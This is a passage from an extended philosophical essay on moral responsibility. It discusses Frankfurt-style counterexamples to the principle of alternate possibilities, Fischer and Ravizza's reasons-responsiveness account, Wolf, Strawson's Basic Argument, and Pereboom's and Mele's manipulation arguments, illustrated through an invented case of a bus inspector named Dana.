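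If the sign is infallible, then either the sign or something that always accompanies it determined Jones's decision in advance. Libertarians will then deny that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt can't use the case against them without assuming that they are wrong. Now suppose the sign is fallible and, to invent a figure, Jones decides as Black wants 95 times out of 100 when his face twitches. Black sees the twitch and does nothing. There was still a 5 per cent chance that Jones would decide the other way with nobody to stop him, which is a full alternative and not just a "flicker of freedom".

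Frankfurt pointed out that nothing earlier need have determined the twitch. This satisfies the libertarian's demand for openness in the events before it, but raises the question of whether Jones could have avoided twitching. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, explains Ginet's answer. In his view, if Jones could have avoided the twitch, and knew both how to avoid it and what it meant, he is responsible for letting it occur but not for the act that followed. If any of these conditions is missing, Ginet thinks calling Jones responsible just assumes that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

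Fischer has replied to the case where the sign Black relies on is infallible. He argues that whether or not Jones is responsible when something determines his choice, the answer stays the same if we take Black out of the story, so Black's presence doesn't excuse Jones. A libertarian can answer that taking Black away doesn't give Jones an alternative, because the cause of his choice had already removed it. The comparison therefore can't show what difference an alternative would make.

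Frankfurt's case is more of a problem for compatibilists who accept PAP. They think an ordinary person whose choice was determined could have done otherwise, so in their view Black may take away an alternative Jones would have had. If Jones seems just as blameworthy with Black there, they can't explain this away by saying determinism had already excused him.

### Cases that do without the sign

Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, developed a case to escape the dilemma. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make Jones decide as Black wants at a certain moment, unless Jones decides that way on his own at that moment. The process runs whatever Jones is thinking, so Black needs no sign of what Jones will decide. Jones's own deliberation runs alongside it, and nothing determines how the deliberation will end. When the moment comes, Jones makes the decision Black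 wants, on his own.

The difficulty is that Black's process must be able to stop Jones even if his deliberation is about to produce a different decision at that moment. To do that, it must already have disabled whatever in his brain would have carried that decision out. The case then resembles one that David Hunt proposed, in which every neural pathway to a different decision is blocked. By chance, the only open pathway is the one Jones's thoughts were following anyway, so they never run into a block.

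Critics object that if Jones's brain allows only one decision, its structure determines that decision, which brings back the problem of the infallible sign. Hunt can reply that the blocks did not cause Jones's decision, just as the locked door did not cause Locke's man to stay. This difference is real, but it will not satisfy a libertarian who requires more than one decision to be possible given everything about Jones's brain.

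In Pereboom's case, Tax Evasion, Joe is deciding whether to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only if a moral reason first occurred to him with a certain force. This could happen at any moment before he decides, and even if it did, he might still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if it detects the moral reason. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats on his own.

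The device responds to a step Joe would have to take before deciding otherwise, so it doesn't need to predict his decision. Until he decides, nothing guarantees that he won't take that step. Philosophers call this a buffered case because the extra step separates the agent from the alternative. In *Black the Libertarian*, Hunt answers the dilemma with a similar case, in which the agent can decide to act otherwise only after considering it, and never considers it.

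For Dana, the step might be a vivid thought of an injured passenger. The natural objection is that she could have thought about the passengers, and that not doing so is a large part of what we blame her for. *Blameworthiness and Buffered Alternatives* (2016) argues that agents in buffered cases may well be blameworthy, but that they had a relevant alternative. If the thought could have come to Dana only by chance, it was hardly an alternative she could take, but if she could have brought it to mind with effort, she had the alternative of making that effort. A defender of the case can reply that she had no idea that merely thinking about the passengers would save her from blame, since thinking about them is not checking the brakes.

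Philosophers are still debating buffered cases. Hunt and Shabo defend them against criticism from Franklin and Palmer. In *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*, Paskell (2025) observes that defenders of PAP have familiar replies to most Frankfurt-style cases, and poses a new dilemma for the buffered ones.

Even if one of these cases is soundly constructed, a defender of PAP can refuse to blame the agent. Widerker asks what the agent should have done instead. If there is no satisfactory answer, he thinks it was unreasonable to expect the agent to do anything else, and so unreasonable to blame the agent. Frankfurt's supporters can reply that this would be a good defence for someone who had looked for another option and found none, but Dana did not look. On Strawson's account of resentment, the passenger resents the lack of concern Dana showed by signing, which was the same with or without the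 device in her head.

### Whether Black could take the ability away

Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, thinks all these cases make a mistake at an earlier step. They require that Black be able to cause Jones to perform an action he can't avoid, and she doubts that anyone can do this to another person. If an earthquake shook Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, Jim would not be dancing. She thinks the same is true of decisions. Black could set off events in Jones's brain that match those that occur when he decides, but they would not be a decision, because they would not come from Jones's own deliberation or his response to the situation.

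Threats and persuasion get people to act, but Alvarez argues that they always leave refusal possible, even if refusing would be terrible. She also doubts that compulsions remove the ability to refrain. Someone who washes his hands compulsively can hold back on any particular occasion, and the compulsion lies in the pattern of his behavior. So if Black had intervened, either Jones would not have acted or he would have performed an act he could have avoided.

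Alvarez takes PAP to require only that the agent could have refrained, not that he could have done something else. She applies this to Hunt's case too, since Jones's thoughts might have stopped before he reached a decision. Fischer later described a device that kills the agent instantly if he is about to decide otherwise. Alvarez answers that even this agent could have refrained, because whether he acted depended on whether he decided to. That protects PAP, but it requires so little of an alternative that dying before signing would count as refraining, and few people mean this when they say that Dana could have refrained from signing.

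Alvarez also reports an objection by Vihvelin. Even if Black's intervention would have made Jones unable to do otherwise, Black did not intervene, so it does not follow that Jones was actually unable to do otherwise. It would be a similar mistake to infer that a man who took the train to London, and would otherwise have taken the coach, could not have stayed at home. Frankfurt's defenders will say that Jones's case is different, because Black would have blocked every attempt to do otherwise. Vihvelin's objection is easiest to accept if "could have done otherwise" refers to Jones's general abilities, which an unused device leaves intact.

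Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, argues that changing the meaning of "could" won't rescue PAP. He reads Frankfurt as giving a recipe for counterexamples. A defender of PAP first supplies a case in which someone is not responsible because she could not have done otherwise, in the defender's preferred sense of "could". Ann, for example, steals a bag because of an irresistible compulsion. We then change the case so that Ann steals the bag for her own reasons, and the compulsion would have taken over only if she had decided not to. She still seems unable to do otherwise in the same sense, but now she seems responsible.

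The recipe is a problem for List's proposal that we hold fixed only the agent's psychological state and the fundamental laws. On this proposal, the idle Black does not remove Jones's alternative. But Kaiserman points out that it also gives the compulsive Ann an alternative, because her state of mind is consistent with somebody arriving in time to cure her. A defender could instead define "could" so that it ignores obstacles that played no part in causing the act. This gives the right verdicts, but Kaiserman thinks only the causes of the act then explain them. He compares this definition to claiming that only people who can walk on Mars are bachelors, and then giving "can" a special meaning that makes the claim true.

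Young (2016), in *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities as Sufficient but not Necessary*, gives up the claim that responsibility always requires an available alternative. He holds that being able to do otherwise is enough to make someone responsible, provided she was aware of an alternative and it was morally acceptable. For cases like Jones's, he adds a twin-world condition. If Jones performs the same act in a world that differs only in that he has alternatives, he is responsible for it in both worlds. An agent who meets neither condition is not responsible.

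Young's twin-world condition gives the expected result for Jones, but it seems to give the wrong one for the Jones who panicked. He had already decided on the act, so he would have done the same thing in a world without the threat. The condition therefore seems to make him responsible, although he acted from terror alone. An impatient Black who took control without waiting for a sign would create the same problem whenever Jones was going to do what Black wanted anyway. Responsibility depends on why Jones acted, as well as on whether he would have acted the same way in another world.

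### What a complete record would show about Black

Philosophers who debate these cases usually discuss twitches and inclinations, not complete records of causes, so the claims below about causal transparency are inferences from their arguments.

Black could not escape Kane and Widerker's dilemma by learning more about the causes of Dana's choice. Suppose he knew the laws of nature and her whole causal history up to the moment before she decided, which would give him the best possible sign of what she would do. If those causes determined her choice, the sign would be infallible, but a libertarian would deny that she was responsible, so the case would fall on the determinist side of the dilemma. If the causes left a 30 per cent chance that she would go out to the bus, Black could not know that it was safe to wait, even with perfect information. He would have to risk losing, which would leave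 her an alternative, or intervene in advance, which would make him a cause of her signature.

Black isn't in the record that Dana reads afterwards, because his idle device contributed nothing to her choice. She could read all of it without learning that her signature was unavoidable. If PAP is true, a complete record of causes can therefore leave out a fact that would excuse her. If Frankfurt is right, the omission doesn't matter, because the device is irrelevant to blame and the record includes what brought about her choice.

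This does not mean that she is still blameworthy if the record shows that her choice was determined. Determinism differs from Black in the respect Frankfurt thought important. Black makes the act unavoidable without bringing it about, whereas determining causes do both. Fischer uses this difference to show that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's conclusion about Jones. The incompatibilist can say that Jones is responsible if nothing determined his choice, even though Black had closed off the alternatives, and still maintain that the way a determined choice comes about makes it unfree. *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)* similarly argues that responsible agents may not need alternatives but do need certain powers, which are arguably incompatible with determinism.

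Frankfurt believed that his own principle was compatible with determinism, because a person can do something unavoidable and also do it because she really wants to. That is true of Dana's signature, but an incompatibilist will ask where the wanting came from. Both sides can agree with Fischer that what actually led to an act is enough to settle whether the agent is responsible, but they disagree about which features of that history matter.

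### If the agent knows about Black

In the usual story, Jones does not know that Black exists. Frankfurt's example of the threat suggests that knowing would not by itself excuse him, though applying the example to Black is again an inference. The Jones who was ready to give in knew about the threat, and Frankfurt still held him responsible because the threat was not why he acted. By the same reasoning, if Dana knows about the device but signs because she wants to go home, her knowledge does not excuse her.

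The verdict may be different if Dana signs because she knows that resistance is useless. Fischer makes a similar distinction between two drug addicts who are both content with their addiction. One takes the drug only because he believes he couldn't resist it, and the other takes it because he wants it and may not even know that he couldn't resist. On Frankfurt's account, only the addict who acts on his own desire is responsible. If Dana would have checked the brakes without the device, and signs only because she is certain it would defeat her, Frankfurt's principle excuses her too. A complete record could help by showing which reason she acted on. Without it, she might later persuade herself that she signed because of the device, when she had been looking for an excuse to go home early.

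Knowing about the device also gives Dana a new option. Fischer dismissed the flicker of freedom because Jones could not use it deliberately. If Dana understands the device, she may be able to start towards the bus intending to make Black force her to sign, so that the signature will not be her own doing. The bus goes out either way, but she now has a reason to resist and a way to do it. Ginet's point about signs also applies, since someone who knows which sign keeps the device idle, and can avoid giving it, may be responsible for giving it. This works only if the device leaves her time to form the intention. If it does, the case is no longer a clean counterexample to PAP, because she had an alternative that mattered, and she may deserve blame for signing without resistance.

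## Responsiveness to reasons

If what actually led to an act settles whether the agent is responsible, a compatibilist still has to say which features of that history matter. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that the process leading to the act must have been sensitive to reasons. They distinguish regulative control, the power to choose between open alternatives, from guidance control, which an agent can have even when only one course is open to her. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control. Fischer calls this position semicompatibilism, because it holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not the ability to do otherwise is. Its defenders can therefore accept van Inwagen's conclusion that Dana could not have done otherwise if determinism is true, and still blame her.

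### Guidance control

Dana has guidance control over signing if her signing comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately reasons-responsive. Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean whatever in the agent's psychology produced the act. In Dana's case, this was tired, hurried deliberation about whether to walk out to the bus.

They test the mechanism rather than the whole agent because of cases like Black's. His device would have made Dana sign even if a colleague had mentioned an odd noise, so she would not have responded to the warning. But the device was idle, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can leave it out and ask how the process that produced the act would have handled other reasons.

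Handling reasons well takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and acts. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definitions. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and she recognises the reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
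- **Weak reactivity.** There is at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and she recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it. The reason need not be moral.

Receptivity to reasons has to be regular, as an example about a concert ticket shows. Suppose you buy a ticket for $50. You would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless you could explain this, we would doubt that you grasped reasons at all, even though you got the $5 million case right.

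Fischer and Ravizza require only weak reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. People often see what they ought to do and fail to do it, and we don't usually conclude that they were unable to. If people were responsible only when they would act on most of the reasons they recognised, those who most often failed to act on such reasons would have the best excuse.

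The mechanism must also be the agent's own. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) argues that agents come to own a mechanism by "taking responsibility", which people normally do gradually as they grow up. The agent comes to see that her choices affect the world, and she accepts that they can make her a fair target for reactions such as resentment. Both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. Dana had held them for years before the evening she signed.

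### Testing Dana

To apply the test, we hold Dana's way of deciding fixed and vary the reasons. The results below are invented to show one way the test might turn out.

| What is different | What she notices | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She hasn't looked at the brakes, and people will ride on the bus | Signs |
| She would earn a £5 bonus for checking | The money isn't worth the walk | Signs |
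| She would earn a £500 bonus for checking | The money is well worth the walk | Checks |
| A colleague is watching | She would be caught | Checks |
| A neighbour's child will be on the bus | This is reason enough to check | Signs, and feels bad about it |

This Dana is regularly receptive, because she sees the larger bonus as a better reason than the smaller one and recognises a moral reason when she thinks of the child. She is also weakly reactive, since either the £500 or the colleague would have got her to act. She therefore passes the test even though no moral reason in the table moves her to act. We would hardly want to excuse a woman who would check the brakes for £500 but not for a child, though the test may seem too easy to pass.

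Two other versions of Dana are not responsive to reasons. One lacks receptivity because an illness has left her unable to take in anything that counts against signing, so she does not see the bonus, the colleague or the child as a reason to check. The other lacks reactivity because she has a compulsion to complete forms. She sees the force of every reason but would sign whatever the reason was. An observer would see a tired woman signing a form in all three cases.

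### Whether weak reactivity is enough

Alfred Mele objected using the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, because fire frightens him even more. That one possible reaction makes his mechanism weakly reactive, yet it is hard to believe that he has the control that responsibility requires.

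In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answer that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, which makes him importantly different from someone whose brain is under electronic control. They therefore count him as responsible for staying at home but would not be inclined to blame him for it. In their terms, a responsible agent is a candidate for praise or blame, but whether anyone should actually praise or blame her is a further question.

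This reply saves the definition, but passing the test then does not settle whether Dana deserves blame, which is what we wanted to know. We also have to ask how strong a reason it would have taken to move her. Fischer later said he could accept a stricter condition, with what he called "spheres of responsiveness", so that a reaction found only in an extreme situation might not be enough. He admitted that the borders of these spheres would be hard to draw. Dana should fall inside them wherever they are drawn, because having a colleague in the room is ordinary at a depot. If she had been awake for thirty hours and only smoke from the wheels would have roused her, her case would have been much closer to Fred's.

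Todd and Tognazzini attack the other half of the test. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His mechanism's receptivity seems regular enough, since nobody's is perfect. The mechanism is also reactive, since in at least one possible situation he would refrain from slapping Jessica to spare her pain. Tony therefore passes the test, but he could not have recognised his only reason not to slap you, so it seems unfair to blame him.

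Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd pattern is not regular. Tony would then fail the test whenever the same mechanism operated, so he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain matters. Todd and Tognazzini consider treating receptivity as uniform, either across all reasons or across all reasons of one type. The first proposal implausibly denies that anyone could have a local blind spot. The second doesn't help with an agent who is blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, when no other type is present. They recommend adding the condition that the agent recognises her actual reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation where she has that reason and the same mechanism operates.

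This is a good repair, and it matters for Dana, whose reason to check was the danger to the passengers. If months of routine had left her able to notice bonuses and colleagues but not that danger, she might still have counted as responsible under the original test, but not under the amended one.

### Telling one mechanism from another

The test holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, so we need to know what counts as the same mechanism. Suppose a colleague's arrival would have startled Dana awake. We could say that her usual way of deciding would have responded to a new reason, or that an alert way of deciding would have replaced a drowsy one. On the second description, how she would have acted in the colleague's presence is not evidence about the drowsy mechanism that actually operated.

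The answer depends on how much detail we use to describe the mechanism. If we include every detail of her brain, hardly any change in her reasons would leave the mechanism the same. If we say only that she was "deliberating", nearly everyone who thinks before acting shares her mechanism, including people who deliberate far better than she did that evening.

Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as she actually was, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. An idle device does not change what she was actually like. Fischer found the idea attractive but doubted it would avoid the difficulty, because we would have to say which changes leave us with "the agent as she actually was". The same question arises about Dana after a colleague has startled her awake.

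A complete record would list the causes of her choice without sorting them into mechanisms, so it would not settle the matter. The best approach is probably to hold fixed whatever affected how well she could handle reasons, such as her exhaustion, and vary the reasons themselves. Some cases will still be borderline, as they are when we ordinarily judge that somebody was too tired to think.

### Whether the test brings alternatives back

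Dana checks the brakes in two rows of the table, and these can look like the alternatives that Fischer and Ravizza said their account doesn't need. Fischer replies that the other situations only help to describe the process that actually operated, and that Dana need not have been able to reach them. Similarly, a glass locked in a cupboard where nobody can drop it is still fragile.

The reply works for most of the theory, because PAP is about whether Dana could have done otherwise with the reasons she had that evening, and in both of those rows she has a reason she did not have then. But Fischer and Ravizza also claim that reactivity is all of a piece, so that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had for going out, his daughter's wedding. If "can" means that this was possible given the whole past and the laws of nature, determinism makes the claim false. A semicompatibilist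 has to mean that the mechanism is of a kind that responds to such reasons, whether or not it could have done so on that occasion.

Smith, Vihvelin and Fara appeal to much the same facts as Fischer about what an agent would do in other circumstances. They conclude that she could have done otherwise, whereas Fischer concludes that she is responsible even if she could not. Someone who thinks it unfair to blame Dana unless she could have responded that evening, with everything as it was, will not accept guidance control as a substitute for that ability. Frankfurt-style cases are the main reason to think that requiring this ability is too strong a demand.

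### Sartorio on actual causes

Carolina Sartorio thinks a theory of this kind should not need other possible situations, or mechanisms. According to a review of her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an agent's freedom in acting depends entirely on the causes of the act. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions do not always seem to be among those causes.

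Sartorio's proposal depends on counting absences as causes. Dana signed partly because she was tired and partly because nobody had mentioned an odd noise. With a compulsion to complete forms, she might have signed for the same positive reasons, but the lack of a warning would not have been among the causes, because a warning would have made no difference to her. The ordinary Dana and the compulsive one therefore have different causal histories, and on Sartorio's view this difference makes the ordinary Dana free. Sartorio also denies that the causes of a cause must be causes of the act, so Dana's schooling might have helped cause her temperament without being a cause of her signature.

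Many philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything. It is also hard to see how we could learn that the missing warning was a cause without asking what Dana would have done if she had heard it. Even that question can mislead, because with Black's device in her head she would have signed anyway, yet Sartorio needs the missing warning to be a cause in that case too. In a reply to critics, Sartorio (2018) says that she deliberately left open what makes such causal claims true, partly because she is not sure which theory of causation is right. She allows that facts about abilities might underlie them. If so, her view and Fischer's are closer than they first appear.

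On her view, a record that listed only events would be incomplete, because it would leave out the silence about the noise, which is part of what made Dana free. A complete record would also include the absences that made a difference, but not the countless other things that didn't happen that evening and wouldn't have mattered if they had.

### Frankfurt on identification and Wolf on sanity

Frankfurt also proposed what responsibility needs in place of alternatives. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked whether the desire that moves someone to act is one she wants to be moved by. He used the term "second-order volition" for a desire to be moved by a particular desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of two addicts, each with an irresistible craving for a drug. The unwilling addict wants some other desire to move him instead,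 so he does not take the drug of his own free will. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, so he does take it of his own free will, even though he could not have refused it.

Dana identifies with her desire to go home if she is content to be the sort of inspector who acts on it. But if she despises her own laziness and, even as she signs, wishes she cared more about the passengers, then on Frankfurt's formula she does not sign of her own free will. Yet we don't normally excuse people for giving in to a temptation they disapprove of, provided they could have resisted it. T. M. Scanlon separates whether a desire is truly one's own from whether one is responsible for acting on it, and notes that the answers coincide for the unwilling addict. For the ashamed Dana, they seem to differ. Guidance control handles her case better, because a colleague's presence in the room would still have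 stopped her from signing.

Gary Watson raised a different problem. Someone can be as divided about her second-order desires as about her first-order ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes the attempts to solve it. Frankfurt came to require that the agent's commitment be unopposed, and later that it be active and wholehearted. Watson appealed to what the agent judges valuable, and Michael Bratman to the long-term policies that keep her life coherent. David Velleman asked why the part of a person's psychology that Watson chose should represent her, and the same question applies to the other proposals.

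Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argued that people can act on desires they fully endorse and still not be responsible. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father, takes over his values and has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. JoJo meets Frankfurt's condition because he fully endorses the desires he acts on. Wolf nevertheless thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She adds a condition of sanity, which is roughly the ability to know what one is doing and to tell right from wrong. She thinks we should require this instead of requiring that people create themselves, which is impossible.

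Wolf relied on readers to share her verdict about JoJo, but they may not. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's intuitions do not seem to support her verdict. Her condition could still be right, but it would need an argument beyond the example. One argument is that it makes no sense to demand that someone respect a reason he is unable to see, which is also why Tony seemed to have an excuse. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of receptivity to some moral reasons would excuse JoJo if no moral reason ever registered with him. If he could see that it would be wrong to torture his friends but not that it would be wrong to torture his subjects, his case would be like Tony's.

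Wolf also treats praise and blame differently. If one of Dana's colleagues cares so much about the passengers that she could not bring herself to make a false entry, Wolf would still praise her honesty. Wolf thinks the ability to act worse would not have made the colleague freer. But she thinks it unreasonable to blame someone who could not have acted on the right reasons, so she holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have acted otherwise. She argues, much as List does, that this ability is compatible with determinism in physics because physical determinism does not imply psychological determinism.

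### What the record shows about Dana's reasons

A record of what happened cannot directly show what would have happened if Dana's reasons had been different, but it can contain good evidence of it. Suppose she waited for her supervisor to leave before she picked up the form. Then she was responding to the risk of being caught, and would probably have gone out to the bus if he had stayed. Or suppose she thought of the passengers for a moment and put the thought aside. That would meet Todd and Tognazzini's extra condition outright, because she actually recognised the reason she had. Both facts would count against her, even though each would also be a cause of her choice.

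The same record might instead contain evidence that she could not respond to reasons. On her last few shifts she may have walked past a flat tyre and not answered to her name. If an illness had destroyed her ability to take in reasons, she had an excuse when she signed. The record is equally complete in both cases, so its completeness can't be what excuses her. The pages about her schooling and childhood help explain why she decided as she did, but they do not change how responsive to reasons her way of deciding was. Nobody can put Dana back at her desk to see what she would do with a colleague watching, but engineers can come closer to this with a program by replaying its decision with one factor changed.

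Reading the record could affect Dana's responsibility for what she does afterward, because the mechanism she acts from must be her own. Mele imagined Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that determinism rules out responsibility. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he no longer thinks he is a fair target for resentment. He therefore fails the condition, and on Fischer and Ravizza's original account he is not responsible for what he does. They accepted this at first, comparing him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. But unlike the sailor, who has lost control of his boat, Phil still knows that his choices make a difference. Fischer later said he was unsure about the case but willing to consider dropping the condition.

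He should drop it. Otherwise, if Dana read the record and became convinced that nobody deserves blame, she could sign falsely the next evening and not be blameworthy, even though she decided in exactly the same way as before and nothing in the record excuses her.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that someone else might have designed Dana's way of deciding to pass each of these tests.

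## Being the source of one's own character, and manipulation

The worry that someone could have designed Dana's way of deciding concerns where her choice came from. It rests on the source condition, which requires that an act originate in the agent in the right way, regardless of how many alternatives the agent had.

Compatibilists accept the source condition too. Guidance control includes a version of it, since the mechanism behind the act has to be the agent's own. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out a much stricter version. Pereboom agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility does not depend on alternatives, but he holds that a person is not the source of an act in the required way if factors beyond her control determined it. The standard Waller calls ultimacy is even more demanding, since it requires people to control the features of their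 own psychology that lead them to decide as they do.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody could have ultimacy. He is the son of P. F. Strawson, who thought that no theory about causes could make people give up resentment. Applied to Dana, the younger Strawson's "Basic Argument" goes like this:

1. When Dana acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is, mentally speaking.
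2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make that choice only in the light of preferences, values and ideals that she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those earlier values too, in the light of values that were earlier still, and so on.
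6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
7. So Dana is not truly responsible for what she does.

Suppose she signed because she cared more about getting home than about a small risk to strangers. At thirty she might have tried to become more conscientious. But whether she tried, and how well she succeeded, would have depended on what she was like at thirty, which depended on what she had been like at twenty. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he thinks a person's first attempt to do so comes from heredity and early experience, for which she is not responsible.

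The argument does not assume determinism, because Dana would be no more responsible for chance events that shaped her than for her genes. Robert Kane, a libertarian, holds that people partly make themselves when they struggle between duty and desire and nothing determines which they will act on. Strawson asks why someone whose effort happens to succeed is not merely lucky. He also considers a self that is separate from a person's character and decides how to respond to that character's inclinations. That self's decisions would depend on what it was like, so the regress would start again. Strawson accepts the demand in step 2, as Kant did, but concludes that nobody meets it, whereas Kant concluded that people must somehow create their own characters.

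### Whether responsibility requires self-creation

Compatibilists reject step 2. Strawson explains what he means by "true" responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If people had this kind of responsibility, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. He thinks many atheists believe they are responsible in this way.

Step 2 is plausible for responsibility of that kind, since it is hard to see how anyone could justly suffer for ever because of a character she did not choose. But the passenger can think that Dana deserves his resentment, and perhaps a penalty, without thinking that anything could make it just to torment her. Strawson would answer that every punishment is unfair in the same way. In his view, punishing people for their acts is ultimately no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour. But a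 colleague's presence could have stopped Dana from signing, whereas no reason anyone gave her could have changed her natural hair colour. Strawson would reply that she did not choose to be someone whom only a colleague's presence would stop.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 either. A judge's ruling can be wise because of how she weighs evidence, even though she did not choose the parents and teachers who taught her to weigh it. Strawson needs a reason to think that moral responsibility requires responsibility for the origins of one's character when wisdom does not. Perhaps the best reason is that blame hurts, and it seems unfair to hurt someone for what was ultimately bad luck. This is a fairly strong objection to harsh punishment but a weaker one to resentment or a demand for an explanation.

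Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, allows that the demand for ultimacy might be correct, but objects that it only expresses the incompatibilist's intuition and so cannot be a premise in an argument for incompatibilism. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, finds that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it, and he counts this ambivalence against Strawson's argument. Readers may feel this ambivalence about Robert Harris if they pity him as a child and are angry with him as a man.

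A complete record would show the regress by listing each of Dana's attempts to improve herself and the habits and influences that prompted it, back to an attempt that no earlier one had shaped. Reading this might persuade her of Strawson's conclusion, but no step in his argument depends on what anyone knows, so it applies equally to people whose histories are lost. He also argues that being fully aware of herself as she chose could not make her responsible. He expects people to keep feeling responsible despite the argument. In an interview with Tamler Sommers, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he admits that he can't really accept the conclusion himself, although he thinks it can be proved with complete certainty.

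### The direct argument

Peter van Inwagen has another argument that does not use PAP, and it doesn't require anyone to create herself. Philosophers call it the direct argument. It has the same form as his consequence argument but concerns responsibility instead of choice. Let NRp mean that p is true and nobody is even partly responsible for the fact that p. The two rules are:

- **Rule A:** from □p, infer NRp.
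- **Rule B:** from NRp and NR(p → q), infer NRq.

As before, H describes the world before people existed, L states the laws of nature and D says that Dana signs. Determinism makes □(H → (L → D)) true, so by rule A nobody is responsible for the fact that H → (L → D). Nobody is responsible for H, so by rule B nobody is responsible for the fact that L → D. Nobody is responsible for L either, so by rule B nobody is responsible for D. A Frankfurt-style case does not answer this argument, because none of its premises is about what Dana could have done instead.

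Van Inwagen supported rule B, the transfer principle, with examples. In one, nobody is responsible for the fact that a cobra bites John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that he dies that day if it bites him. So nobody is responsible for his death that day.

In 1994 Mark Ravizza published a counterexample to rule B. A soldier sets off explosives in a glacier, causing an avalanche that crushes an enemy camp. Unknown to her, the glacier was already eroding, and if she had done nothing, a natural avalanche would have crushed the camp at the same time. Nobody is responsible for the erosion, or for the fact that if the glacier is eroding, an avalanche will crush the camp. Rule B therefore implies that nobody is responsible for the fact that an avalanche crushes the camp, but the soldier plainly is.

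Defenders of the direct argument reply that two separate paths led to the camp's destruction, one through the soldier and one through the erosion. They can restrict rule B to cases with a single path. If determinism is true, a single path runs from the distant past through Dana's deliberation to her signature, so the restricted rule still applies to her. Ravizza's example refutes van Inwagen's rule as stated, but it does not show that anyone in Dana's position is responsible.

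The restricted rule still needs support, and McKenna thinks examples like the snakebite cannot provide it, because John doesn't *do* anything when he dies of a bite. We would need examples in which someone deliberates and acts normally, but people can agree that she is not responsible before taking a side on determinism. McKenna thinks only cases of manipulation could meet these conditions.

### Pereboom's four cases

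In each of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage, and does so. Pereboom has Plum meet the conditions compatibilists have proposed for moral responsibility. The decision is in character, because Plum often reasons selfishly, and the desire behind it is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt requires. He would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he can act on moral reasons, as he usually does when the selfish reasons against them are weak.

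**Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing this will ensure that he decides to kill her. He would not have made that decision without their intervention. Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum is not responsible.

**Case 2.** The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life and do not intervene on the day. They made him reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would decide to kill White in exactly these circumstances. Pereboom thinks it would be arbitrary to hold Plum responsible just because decades, rather than seconds, have passed since the programming.

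In **Case 3**, Plum's community trained him to reason as he does in the first two cases, and finished the training before he could resist or alter it. Nobody has tampered with his brain. Pereboom challenges compatibilists to say what makes this Plum responsible if the programmed one is not.

In Case 4, Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. He reasons exactly as he does in the other cases, and the same processes occur in his brain. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible here either, and that the best explanation for the verdict in all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

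### A life planned in advance

Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses a single story. In a deterministic universe, a goddess wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. She works out from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world that a zygote with a particular make-up will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote atom by atom and implants it in a woman. The child, Ernie, grows up as other people do. Thirty years later he thinks over what to do, judges one act best and performs it, which brings about the event.

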